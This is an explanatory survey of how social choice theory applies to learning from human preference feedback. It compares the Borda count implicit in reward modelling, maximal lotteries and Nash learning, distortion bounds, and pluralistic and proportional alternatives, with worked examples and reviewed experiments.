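Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the early 1950s, is the best-known result in social choice theory. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out what Arrow asked of a method for combining individual rankings:

- It must work for any rankings that people might have.
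- It must produce a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B.
- The collective ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank A against B. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more options, the only methods that meet all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

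*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), by Abhilash Mishra, applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that any rule that respects unanimity, avoids cycles and satisfies independence must give all authority to a single annotator. That follows from the theorem, but it doesn't mean that RLHF has a dictator. A single score always yields a complete ranking without cycles. In the ideal case, RLHF also respects unanimity, because the Borda count does, and no annotator dictates the result. So it must violate independence. It does so in the example of misreporting, where blue overtook red after two people changed their verdict on red and green, although nobody changed their verdict on red and blue.

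Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem, that a voting method without dictators or vetoes has to weaken independence. Many methods do so, and they can disagree completely. In one example, 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which resolves a majority cycle by dropping its narrowest majority, elects B. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to these voters' preferences would also rank C first, probably without knowing that fitting the model meant choosing between voting rules.

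The Borda rule is a consequence of the loss function, not the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who learns the vote share for each pair can apply other rules to those shares, including the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace Borda with maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over responses and are covered in the next section.

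Arrow's theorem, too, shows only that some set of preferences will cause problems for any method without a dictator. It doesn't show whether annotators have such preferences, or how often.

Dai and Fleisig add that RLHF differs from the elections in Arrow's framework. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, each annotator compares only a few samples from an unlimited range of possible text.

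Some requirements for elections therefore have no clear equivalent in reward learning. For example, an option that most voters rank first should win an election, but nobody can rank every possible response. Dai and Fleisig rewrite other requirements to cover unseen responses and unseen people. Their version of the Condorcet condition tests whether a response is better by some margin on average across the population, measured by how strongly each person values its features. This is easier to apply to a scoring function, but it changes the standard, because a small group with intense preferences can outweigh a majority in an average but not in a pairwise vote.

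The social choice argument is therefore strongest as a description of the rule that reward modelling applies. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that this rule is bad, since every alternative also lacks some desirable property.

### The case for Borda

One response to the critics is that Borda is right to violate Arrow's independence condition. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) argues that the condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from taking account of how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker condition, under which the collective ranking of two options may also depend on how many other options each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several requirements that nearly all voting rules in use meet.

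Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, an idealisation in which each person has a negligible share of the vote. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by also requiring that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

His condition explains why red wins in the colour example. Red's two supporters rank green between red and blue, so each prefers red to blue by two places. Blue's three supporters rank blue just above red, so each prefers blue by one place. The totals are four for red and three for blue. If each extra option in between indicates a stronger preference, the minority cares enough to outweigh the majority.

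Maskin says his condition still rules out spoilers, by which he means candidates who make a similar candidate lose by drawing off its support. Green isn't a spoiler in this sense. Blue would win if red's supporters moved green to the top or bottom of their rankings. Green helps red only when people place it between red and blue.

Another attraction of the rule, according to Halpern and colleagues, is that it favours broadly acceptable responses. Red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people out of five. For a chatbot that gives similar answers to millions of people, a developer might reasonably prefer a response that everyone finds acceptable to one that 60% love and 40% hate. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard criticism that the rule rewards blandness. A distinctive answer with strong support and strong opposition can lose to one that few people would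 choose first.

The argument from intensity depends on whether the number of options between two responses really reflects strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average value when hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response. But shared tastes break that assumption, and the same paper shows what can go wrong with three options:

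| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The Borda count still ranks B first, with a score of 0.65 to A's 0.6. The largest group ranks A only one place above B, although A is worth 7 points more to them. The 30% group ranks A two places below B, although the difference is only 3 points, because C falls between them.

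In this case the Borda result goes against the majority without benefiting the people who care most. In an election, the parties and candidates determine which options fall between two others, whereas in RLHF this depends on which responses the language model happened to generate for annotators to compare.

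## The case for optimising pairwise preferences directly

Scores rank all responses in a single order, but the majority's preferences may not fit any such ranking. Some researchers conclude that developers should stop fitting scores and instead train the policy directly on pairwise preferences, looking for a policy whose responses people prefer, on average, to those of any other policy.

The best-known version of this idea is *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos, Valko and colleagues. Instead of a reward model, the developer trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Training then aims for a Nash equilibrium between two competing policies, where neither policy's responses would be preferred more often if it alone changed.

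### Predicting a preference from two responses

The simplest preference model is a language model that takes both responses together as input and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. It doesn't have to be consistent across pairs, so it can learn that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it has to process every pair, whereas a model that scores responses individually only has to process each response once.

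Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, start from a cheaper design called the general preference model. It reads each response once, turns it into a short vector $v(y)$, and combines the vectors with a matrix $W$:

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(v(y)^\top W\, v(y')\big), \qquad W^\top = -W$$

The condition on $W$ means that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the quantity inside $\sigma$, so the two probabilities always sum to one.

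If each vector has two numbers and a fixed length, every response is a point on a circle, and it beats any response less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. But this model cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three, because all three would have to lie less than half a turn ahead of it. Vectors with more numbers can represent this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that, however many numbers the vectors have, there is some cycle that they cannot represent together with a response that beats all its members.

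Their solution is to add an ordinary score back in:

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\underbrace{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{v(y)^\top W\, v(y')}_{\text{cycles}}\big)$$

The score can now place one response above all the others, while the vectors represent any cycle among the rest.

### The game between two policies

Suppose two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly drawn person picks the better response. Let $P_x(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that this person picks the response from $\pi$. The target is

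$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P_x(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The first player chooses the policy with the highest win rate against whichever opponent beats it most often. Because the game is symmetric, this policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

Voting theorists already had a name for this solution. Define the majority margin as $M_x(y,y') = P_x(y \succ y') - P_x(y' \succ y)$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over responses whose average margin is never negative:

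$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[M_x(y,y')\big] \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every distribution } q.$$

If nobody is indifferent, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 M_x(y,y')$, so the policy with the best worst-case win rate also has the best worst-case margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence and extend it to cases where some people are indifferent, provided those people choose at random. Developers can encourage random choice by shuffling the order of the responses, since people may otherwise tend to pick the first one.

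Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. Others have since rediscovered the idea, including Dudík and co-authors, who studied learning from comparisons. They called it the von Neumann winner, after John von Neumann, whose minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists.

### A worked cycle

Take the three answers to the café question again: the blunt one (A), the gentle one (B) and the neutral list of considerations (C). Suppose the population ranks them like this:

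| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | A | B | C |
| 33% | B | C | A |
| 31% | C | A | B |

Here 67% prefer A to B, 69% prefer B to C, and 64% prefer C to A. The Borda scores are 0.515 for A, 0.510 for B and 0.475 for C, so an ideal Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first and C last, although most people prefer C to A.

The fitted scores are also very close together. A's score is about 0.01 higher than B's and about 0.11 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 53% of people prefer A to C, but only 36% do. If the base policy gives each answer equally often, training with $\beta = 10$ yields A 45% of the time, B 39% and C 16%. At $\beta = 100$, A appears 79% of the time and C almost never.

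The maximal lottery for a three-way cycle gives each response a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 34 points for A over B, 38 for B over C and 28 for C over A. They sum to 100, so the lottery is 38% A, 28% B and 34% C.

To check it, compare each response with a random draw from the lottery. The first three columns of figures give the response's margin in percentage points against each possible draw:

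| Response | Against A (drawn 38%) | Against B (drawn 28%) | Against C (drawn 34%) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +34 | −28 | 0.28 × 34 − 0.34 × 28 = 0 |
| B | −34 | 0 | +38 | 0.34 × 38 − 0.38 × 34 = 0 |
| C | +28 | −38 | 0 | 0.38 × 28 − 0.28 × 38 = 0 |

Each response ties with the lottery, so every mixture of responses does too. A policy that always gives A loses to C by 28 points. B's Borda score is nearly as high as A's, but B gets the smallest weight because a policy that gave B more often would lose to A.

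Huang and colleagues split preferences into a ranking part and a cyclic part. A score has to leave out the cyclic part, which is much larger here. In log-odds, the ranking part gives A a lead of 0.01 over B and 0.12 over C. The cyclic part adds about 0.69 in favour of the majority's choice in every pair, which on its own corresponds to a 67–33 split.

### Why voting theorists favour this lottery

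When a response is the Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the earlier colour example, the lottery picks blue whether or not green is available.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compared nine voting rules for ranking AI systems across different tasks. Maximal lotteries were the only rule with all three properties they looked for. This rule selects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, isn't affected by adding clones of an option, and, when two separate groups reach the same result, gives that result for the combined group too. Without using chance, no rule can have both the first and third properties.

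Maura-Rivero and colleagues also argue that maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. They rely on a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt about collective rankings of lotteries rather than single options. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, only one ranking method respects unanimity, satisfies a version of independence and treats everyone equally, and it ranks the maximal lottery first. One assumption is that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefers every mixture of the two to the worse one. Arrow's theorem still holds for rankings of single options, so avoiding it requires both lotteries and these assumptions. Halpern and colleagues add an argument from average welfare, which the next section considers.

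### Approaching the equilibrium by self-play

When there are only a few possible responses, linear programming can find the maximal lottery exactly. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so developers approximate the lottery by training the model against itself.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) presents a self-play method that aims for the minimax winner, another name for the maximal lottery. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' implementation, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt. Each response's reward is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses. A reinforcement learning step then makes responses with higher rewards more likely, and the process repeats.

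This reward is a Borda score, but the opponents come from the current policy, so the score changes as the policy does. If the policy in the café example starts giving A too often, C becomes more common because it wins 64% of its comparisons with A. As C becomes more common, B's score rises, and as B becomes more common, A's score rises. This correction doesn't happen with a fixed score, because its ranking stays the same however often the policy gives each answer.

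Huang and colleagues train with a related method, in which each round multiplies a response's probability by an exponential of its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P_x(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. They estimate the win rates from five sampled responses per prompt. They propose a variant that puts more weight on the ranking part of the preference model in early rounds and gradually brings in the cyclic part. They prove that after $T$ rounds the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

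The proof applies to the average of all the rounds' policies. In a cycle, individual policies can keep changing from round to round while their average converges. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' pseudocode therefore returns a mixture of every round's policy, but Huang and colleagues' experiments evaluate each round's policy separately, which the proof doesn't cover.

Developers usually keep a penalty for leaving the base policy as well. Halpern and colleagues describe a version in which each player pays $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the base policy. The equilibrium then satisfies

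$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(P_x(y \succ \pi^{*})/\tau\big).$$

This has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, except that a response's win rate against the policy itself replaces its score.

### Experiments with invented voters

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model without instruction tuning. They asked it for its favourite colour and generated 2,048 comparisons for each invented population. They trained one copy on a Bradley–Terry reward model with proximal policy optimisation, and another by self-play.

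In the population of five people where blue is the Condorcet winner, the RLHF copy chose red almost every time and the self-play copy chose blue. When the researchers removed green, both chose blue. With three people whose preferences form a balanced cycle, the self-play copy chose each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF copy always chose green.

The red and blue result is good evidence that the Borda problem can persist in actual training. The cycle result depends more on the set-up. An ideal fit would leave the base policy unchanged, but the researchers had removed the KL penalty, so a tiny accidental difference in scores could push the model entirely to one colour. The self-play copy trained for 30 epochs and the RLHF copy for four, and a tenth of each self-play batch was sampled uniformly from the colours. The self-play copy also received the exact vote shares from the dataset,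 so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn people's preferences well enough.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues point to earlier work on summarising text for more realistic evidence. Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that Nash learning produced better summaries than their RLHF baseline. A language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries, so the second finding isn't direct evidence about what people prefer.

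### Experiments with chat models

Huang and colleagues first tested whether their models could learn cycles. They built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four responses to each prompt on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They chose three responses so that each beat the next on a different quality, and in some tests added a fourth that beat them all. The general preference model with two-number vectors failed to learn the cycles. The hybrid model learned faster and ended up more accurate than a general preference model with four-number vectors. These tests show what the models can represent, but not whether people's preferences contain such cycles.

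They then trained each kind of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks for the best of four responses. With Gemma-2B-it, accuracy was 55.9% for Bradley–Terry, 56.4% for the better general preference model and 57.6% for the better hybrid. With Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley–Terry and the better general preference model both reached 70.1%, and the hybrid reached 71.0%. These gains are small, and accuracy on a benchmark that marks responses as right or wrong is weak evidence of majority opinion.

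Huang and colleagues used these preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model by self-play. The table gives its win rates against older GPT-4 models after three rounds of training. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2, where win rates are adjusted for response length, and GPT-4-Turbo judged those on Arena-Hard.

| Preference model used in training | AlpacaEval 2, Gemma-based | Arena-Hard, Gemma-based | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-based | Arena-Hard, Llama-based |
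|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1% | 29.9% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| General preference model | 40.3% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, weights changing by round | 44.8% | 46.8% | 41.9% | 44.7% |

Most of the improvement came with the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent cycles. Every trained version used self-play, so the experiment compares preference models and doesn't show whether self-play is better than standard RLHF. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the method that did best on AlpacaEval scored slightly lower than the starting model when it used the Llama-based preference model (7.86 out of 10 against 8.07).

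The weighting schedule doubles the ranking part in the first round and leaves out the cyclic part. Even in the third and last round, the cyclic part has only 42% of its learned strength. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule to start with the cyclic part, the AlpacaEval result fell from 41.9% to 38.7%. The best results therefore came from a policy trained mainly on the ranking, so they are weak evidence that the gains came from modelling cycles.

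To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, one person compared 500 pairs of AlpacaEval responses and agreed with the model on 88% of them. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for that person, but not for a population whose members disagree.

### The preference model can be wrong too

In practice, a learned model supplies the preferences that define the equilibrium, so the model's errors affect the equilibrium too. If the model wrongly predicts that people prefer longer answers, self-play will produce longer answers. Huang and colleagues saw signs of such "reward hacking" with the general preference model. In the Gemma-based experiment, it led to responses about 6% longer on average than Bradley–Terry did. The hybrid with fixed weights produced even longer responses, although the version with changing weights was more concise.

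Defenders can reply that a preference model makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, as Munos and colleagues found for summaries. A win rate also can't exceed one, so a badly misjudged response can't earn an unlimited reward. These points don't remove the problem. Maura-Rivero and colleagues themselves call estimating people's preferences a central challenge, and warn that unrepresentative data would align a model with the wrong values.

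### Is it acceptable to answer by lottery?

Under the maximal lottery, two people who ask the same question about a sister's café could get different advice by chance. This may be harmless for advice about tone, but it is harder to accept when chance determines how a model assesses someone's conduct or whether it helps with a request.

Halpern and colleagues argue that any single answer has to override one of the majority preferences in the cycle, whereas a lottery preserves the disagreement. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so the lottery only changes how often each answer appears.

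This defence applies better to a policy's behaviour across many conversations than to any single conversation. Each person gets one answer, and in the worked cycle, whichever answer that is, at least 64% of the population would prefer a particular alternative. A developer who cares about consistency could draw one answer at random and give it to everyone. Each answer would have a fair chance before the draw, but the model would then keep giving an answer that a majority would replace. Offering a neutral list doesn't avoid the choice either, because that list is option C, and 69% of people prefer B to it.

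### A narrow majority still takes everything

The lottery preserves disagreement only when majority preferences form a cycle or an exact tie. If the café question has only its blunt and gentle answers and people prefer the gentle one 60–40, the maximal lottery always gives the gentle one, as it would at 51–49. A KL penalty softens this but doesn't prevent it. If the base policy gives each answer half the time, the gentle answer appears 73% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and 99% at $\tau = 0.02$. If cycles are rare in practice, which a later section examines, the maximal lottery will mostly match ordinary majority rule.

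Supporters of majority rule may see nothing wrong with that. Someone who wants each answer to appear in proportion to its support could use random dictatorship, which would give the gentle answer 60% of the time and the blunt one 40%. But a policy that always gave the gentle answer would beat this mixture by 54% to 46%, so the mixture can't be the equilibrium of the preference game.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), Shi and colleagues consider changing the game's payoffs by replacing the raw preference probability with another function of it. They prove that no smooth function of this kind can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target policy, even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Developers who want proportional answers therefore need to change more than the payoffs.

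### Near-copies and very large sets of responses

Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to the answer and its copies. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can affect the lottery, however similar they are to the original.

Suppose we add a response D, a light rewording of A, to the worked cycle. Everyone ranks D right next to A, and 50.1% put it just above. A's entire 38% share of the lottery then goes to D, because D narrowly beats A and does equally well against B and C. The shares for B and C don't change, so most users would hardly notice. A near-copy can do more damage when two different answers are exactly tied. Any mixture of the two is then a maximal lottery, but if we add a rewording of one that wins 50.1% against both originals, it gets all the probability.

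Another doubt is that a model can write so many different texts that a single one is unlikely to beat every other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that majority rule can still identify a good group of responses, called the Smith set. This is the smallest group in which every member beats every response outside it, and it always exists. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, they imagine the set as a collection of good summaries, any of which would be adequate.

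The Smith set can include a response that everyone ranks below another. Suppose three people rank four summaries, from best to worst, as W, X, Y, Z; X, Y, Z, W; and Z, W, X, Y. Majorities prefer W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, so all four summaries are in the Smith set, even though everyone prefers X to Y. The maximal lottery assigns probability one third to each of W, X and Z, and zero to Y. The lottery is therefore a better target than the Smith set alone, but only if self-play gets close enough to the equilibrium to leave Y out.

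## The case that the majority is the wrong target

The Borda count, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery can pick different responses, but they all start from the share of people who prefer one response to another. Some critics object that this share doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. Others think a divided public shouldn't have to accept a single winner.

### What a head count leaves out

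In the Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 80% of a college chatbot's users would rather not read about the grant. Suppose mentioning it annoys each of them slightly, a loss of 1 unit of utility, and gives each of the other 20% a gain of 10 units because the grant could make college affordable. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but users would vote against it 80 to 20. With only two responses to compare, the Borda count and the maximal lottery would also choose the response that leaves the grant out.

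One argument for maximising average utility is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to define what a reward model should learn. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. If society also treats everyone alike, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then it must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. Majority voting can't produce that ranking, because it gives small and large gains the same weight.

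### Why comparisons hide intensity

A developer who accepts this target has to know how large the gains and losses are, but a comparison records only which response someone chose. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately seems to offer a way around this. Under the formula, someone who gains 1 unit from a response picks it 73% of the time and someone who gains 3 units picks it 95% of the time, so stronger preferences affect the totals more.

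That trace isn't enough to recover average utility. Suppose a developer compares a new answer with an old one, and 40% of people gain 3 units from the new answer while 60% lose about 1.4. The people who gain choose it 95% of the time and the people who lose choose it 20% of the time, so the overall split is

$$0.4 \times 0.953 + 0.6 \times 0.198 = 0.50.$$

Suppose 40% of people gain 3 units of utility from a new answer and the other 60% lose 1.4. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, they split about 50–50 between the new answer and the old one, even though the new answer raises average utility by about 0.36 units. If the gains and losses are reversed, average utility falls by 0.36 but the split is the same. It would also be 50–50 if everyone were indifferent. Even unlimited comparisons can't tell these three populations apart if each person provides only one.

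The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens at both ends. Raising someone's gain from 3 units to 30 only increases their chance of choosing the response from 95% to nearly 100%. Halpern and colleagues report that the same ambiguity arises with any curve that isn't a straight line. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for people who always choose the response they value more. No algorithm that learns only from such choices can always rank responses by average utility.

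### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 5 means that for some population, the method delivers only a fifth of what was possible. In their model, each person $i$ values every response between 0 and 1, and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability

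$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose what they value more. At $\eta = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2, they pick the first 73% of the time.

Some loss of utility is unavoidable. Suppose $\eta = 5$ and about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which response is special. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, against 0.010 for each of the others. If there are many responses, the developer will almost certainly choose one of the others and deliver about 40% of the possible utility.

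In general, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves exactly this limit. The proof takes a few lines. Let $U$ stand for average utility, $\pi$ for the Nash policy and $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest average utility. Since $\pi$ wins at least half its comparisons with any policy, it wins at least half against $\pi^*$. A straight-line bound on the logistic curve then gives

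$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big(\tfrac14\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

The $\tfrac14$ is the slope of the curve at its centre, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi) \le 1/(4\ell) = D(\eta)$.

For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues have to use the straight-line bound twice, first to compare the Borda winner with an average response and then to compare that average response with the best one. This gives an upper limit of $D(\eta)^2$, which grows in proportion to $\eta^2$. They also construct populations where RLHF's distortion is close to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, about twice the figure for Nash learning. The exact worst case lies between these bounds.

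| Consistency ($\eta$) | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get weaker as annotators become more consistent, because inconsistency is the only sign in the data that a preference is weak. If everyone always chose the response they valued more, someone with a slight preference would vote the same way as someone with a great deal at stake. All these figures describe the least favourable population, so they don't show that Nash learning would give an ordinary one more utility.

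### When the policy has to stay near its starting point

The upper limit for RLHF applies only when there is no penalty for leaving the base policy. With a penalty, RLHF can do much worse. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and there are three responses, A, B and C. One person in a hundred values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A's average utility is therefore about ten times B's.

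If C appears in the comparison data 100 times as often as A or B, the scores for A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. B beats C 1% of the time and A only 0.5%, so B gets the higher score. If the base policy hardly ever produces C and the penalty keeps it that way, training shifts the policy from A to B, and users get about a tenth of the utility they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee when compared with the best policy that stays equally close to the base policy. The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do without that mismatch, but developers who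 reuse old preference data are likely to have one.

### Learning more from each annotator

A second judgement from the same person can provide some of the information missing from a single comparison. Suppose each person in the example with the new and old answers judges the same pair twice, independently. If everyone is indifferent, half of them will repeat their first choice, compared with 77% in the divided population. The higher rate reveals the conflict but not which side has more at stake, because the mirror-image population also repeats its choices 77% of the time.

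Halpern and colleagues describe stronger results for models in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to learn how tastes vary across the population. The developer can then optimise average utility or any other measure of welfare. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can provide similar information. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel, although longer responses also take more time to read.

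Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the developer applies a majority-based rule to the totals. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit $D(\eta)$ remains for any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses to every rival, however many comparisons each person makes. These rules include the Borda count and the maximal lottery. To guarantee more average utility, a method must sometimes favour a response that a majority would reject in every comparison, so average utility and majority rule are incompatible targets.

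### More than one acceptable answer

A policy with high average utility can still serve some people badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. Training a separate policy for every combination of overlapping groups would protect them, but ten groups would require up to 1,024 policies.

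Some researchers question whether most prompts have a single best answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing one winner can discard answers that are equally valid from another point of view. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

In one study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or unacceptable, with no limit on how many they could accept. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three judges. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two judges.

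This figure is close to the 80% that independent random choices would give, given that the participants accepted 65% of all responses. The individual judgements are more informative, because in 70% of cases a participant accepted more than one response to a prompt, which a forced choice would have hidden. However, someone can accept three responses and still prefer one of them, and the participants didn't rank the responses. The study therefore shows that people often accept a response that would lose a forced choice, but not that they think the responses are equally good.

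### A collection of reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by four of the researchers who later wrote the social choice survey, proposes replacing the single reward model with a weighted collection of reward functions. For any two responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one should match the share of people who prefer it. In the original café example, functions that favour the gentle answer would have 60% of the weight.

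A collection like this can represent a majority cycle, which a single score can't. If Ana's, Ben's and Carla's rankings each have a third of the weight, the collection reproduces their cycle exactly. Each function is still consistent by itself, so a developer can train an ordinary policy on it.

The paper proves that achieving an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ functions. The developer can leave out extreme functions with little loss of accuracy and learn the collection from a limited number of comparisons without knowing which group each annotator belongs to. Halpern and colleagues write that a system could use the resulting policies to show several answers side by side, combine the answers into a consensus statement, select the policy that best fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random each time. Random selection would also help preserve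 the variety of responses that training tends to reduce.

The functions can match the shares without describing real people's views. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, imagine two parties of equal size. One values response A at 1, B at ½ and C at 0, and the other reverses these values. Comparisons between any two responses split 50–50. They would also split 50–50 if half the population ranked the responses B, A, C and the other half ranked them C, A, B. The compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, and the developer can't tell from the pooled comparisons which population it has.

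### Answers in proportion to their support

Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Under majority rule, a one-point lead could determine every answer a model gives on the subject.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each response a probability that reflects how many people rank it first. Pairwise data don't reveal that share directly, but they do limit it. Anyone whose favourite is response $i$ will choose it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed its worst result against any rival:

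$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the earlier example of a cycle, the worst results are 36% for the blunt answer, 33% for the gentle one and 31% for the neutral list. These add up to 100% and match the shares of people who rank each answer first. The maximal lottery gave 38%, 28% and 34%.

The method isn't always so accurate. In Zhong and colleagues' two-party example, it gives each response a probability of one third, although nobody ranks B first. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share. They also prove that a method can't both guarantee every group some representation and always choose a Condorcet winner. Their method has a setting that moves the policy from proportional representation towards the majority's choice.

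One test of the trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning both recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen one about 77% to 78% of the time, but they gave zero probability to at least one film that some people had ranked first. The proportional method won only 60% of its comparisons, but every film got, on average, at least 49% of its proportional share.

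Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to answer users who differed in expertise or preferred style. For style, the lowest proportional share was 50% with their method and 38% with direct preference optimisation, and the win rate fell by less than a percentage point. For expertise, the lowest shares were 14% and 13% respectively. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the responses, so these results show that the method can run on a language model but not that it represents real people well.

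### Protecting the group that the policy serves worst

Proportional representation still gives small groups little influence. An alternative is to judge a policy by how well it serves the group that benefits least. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 units to everyone, while another is worth 3 units to half the population and 1 unit to the other half. Both average 2 units, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

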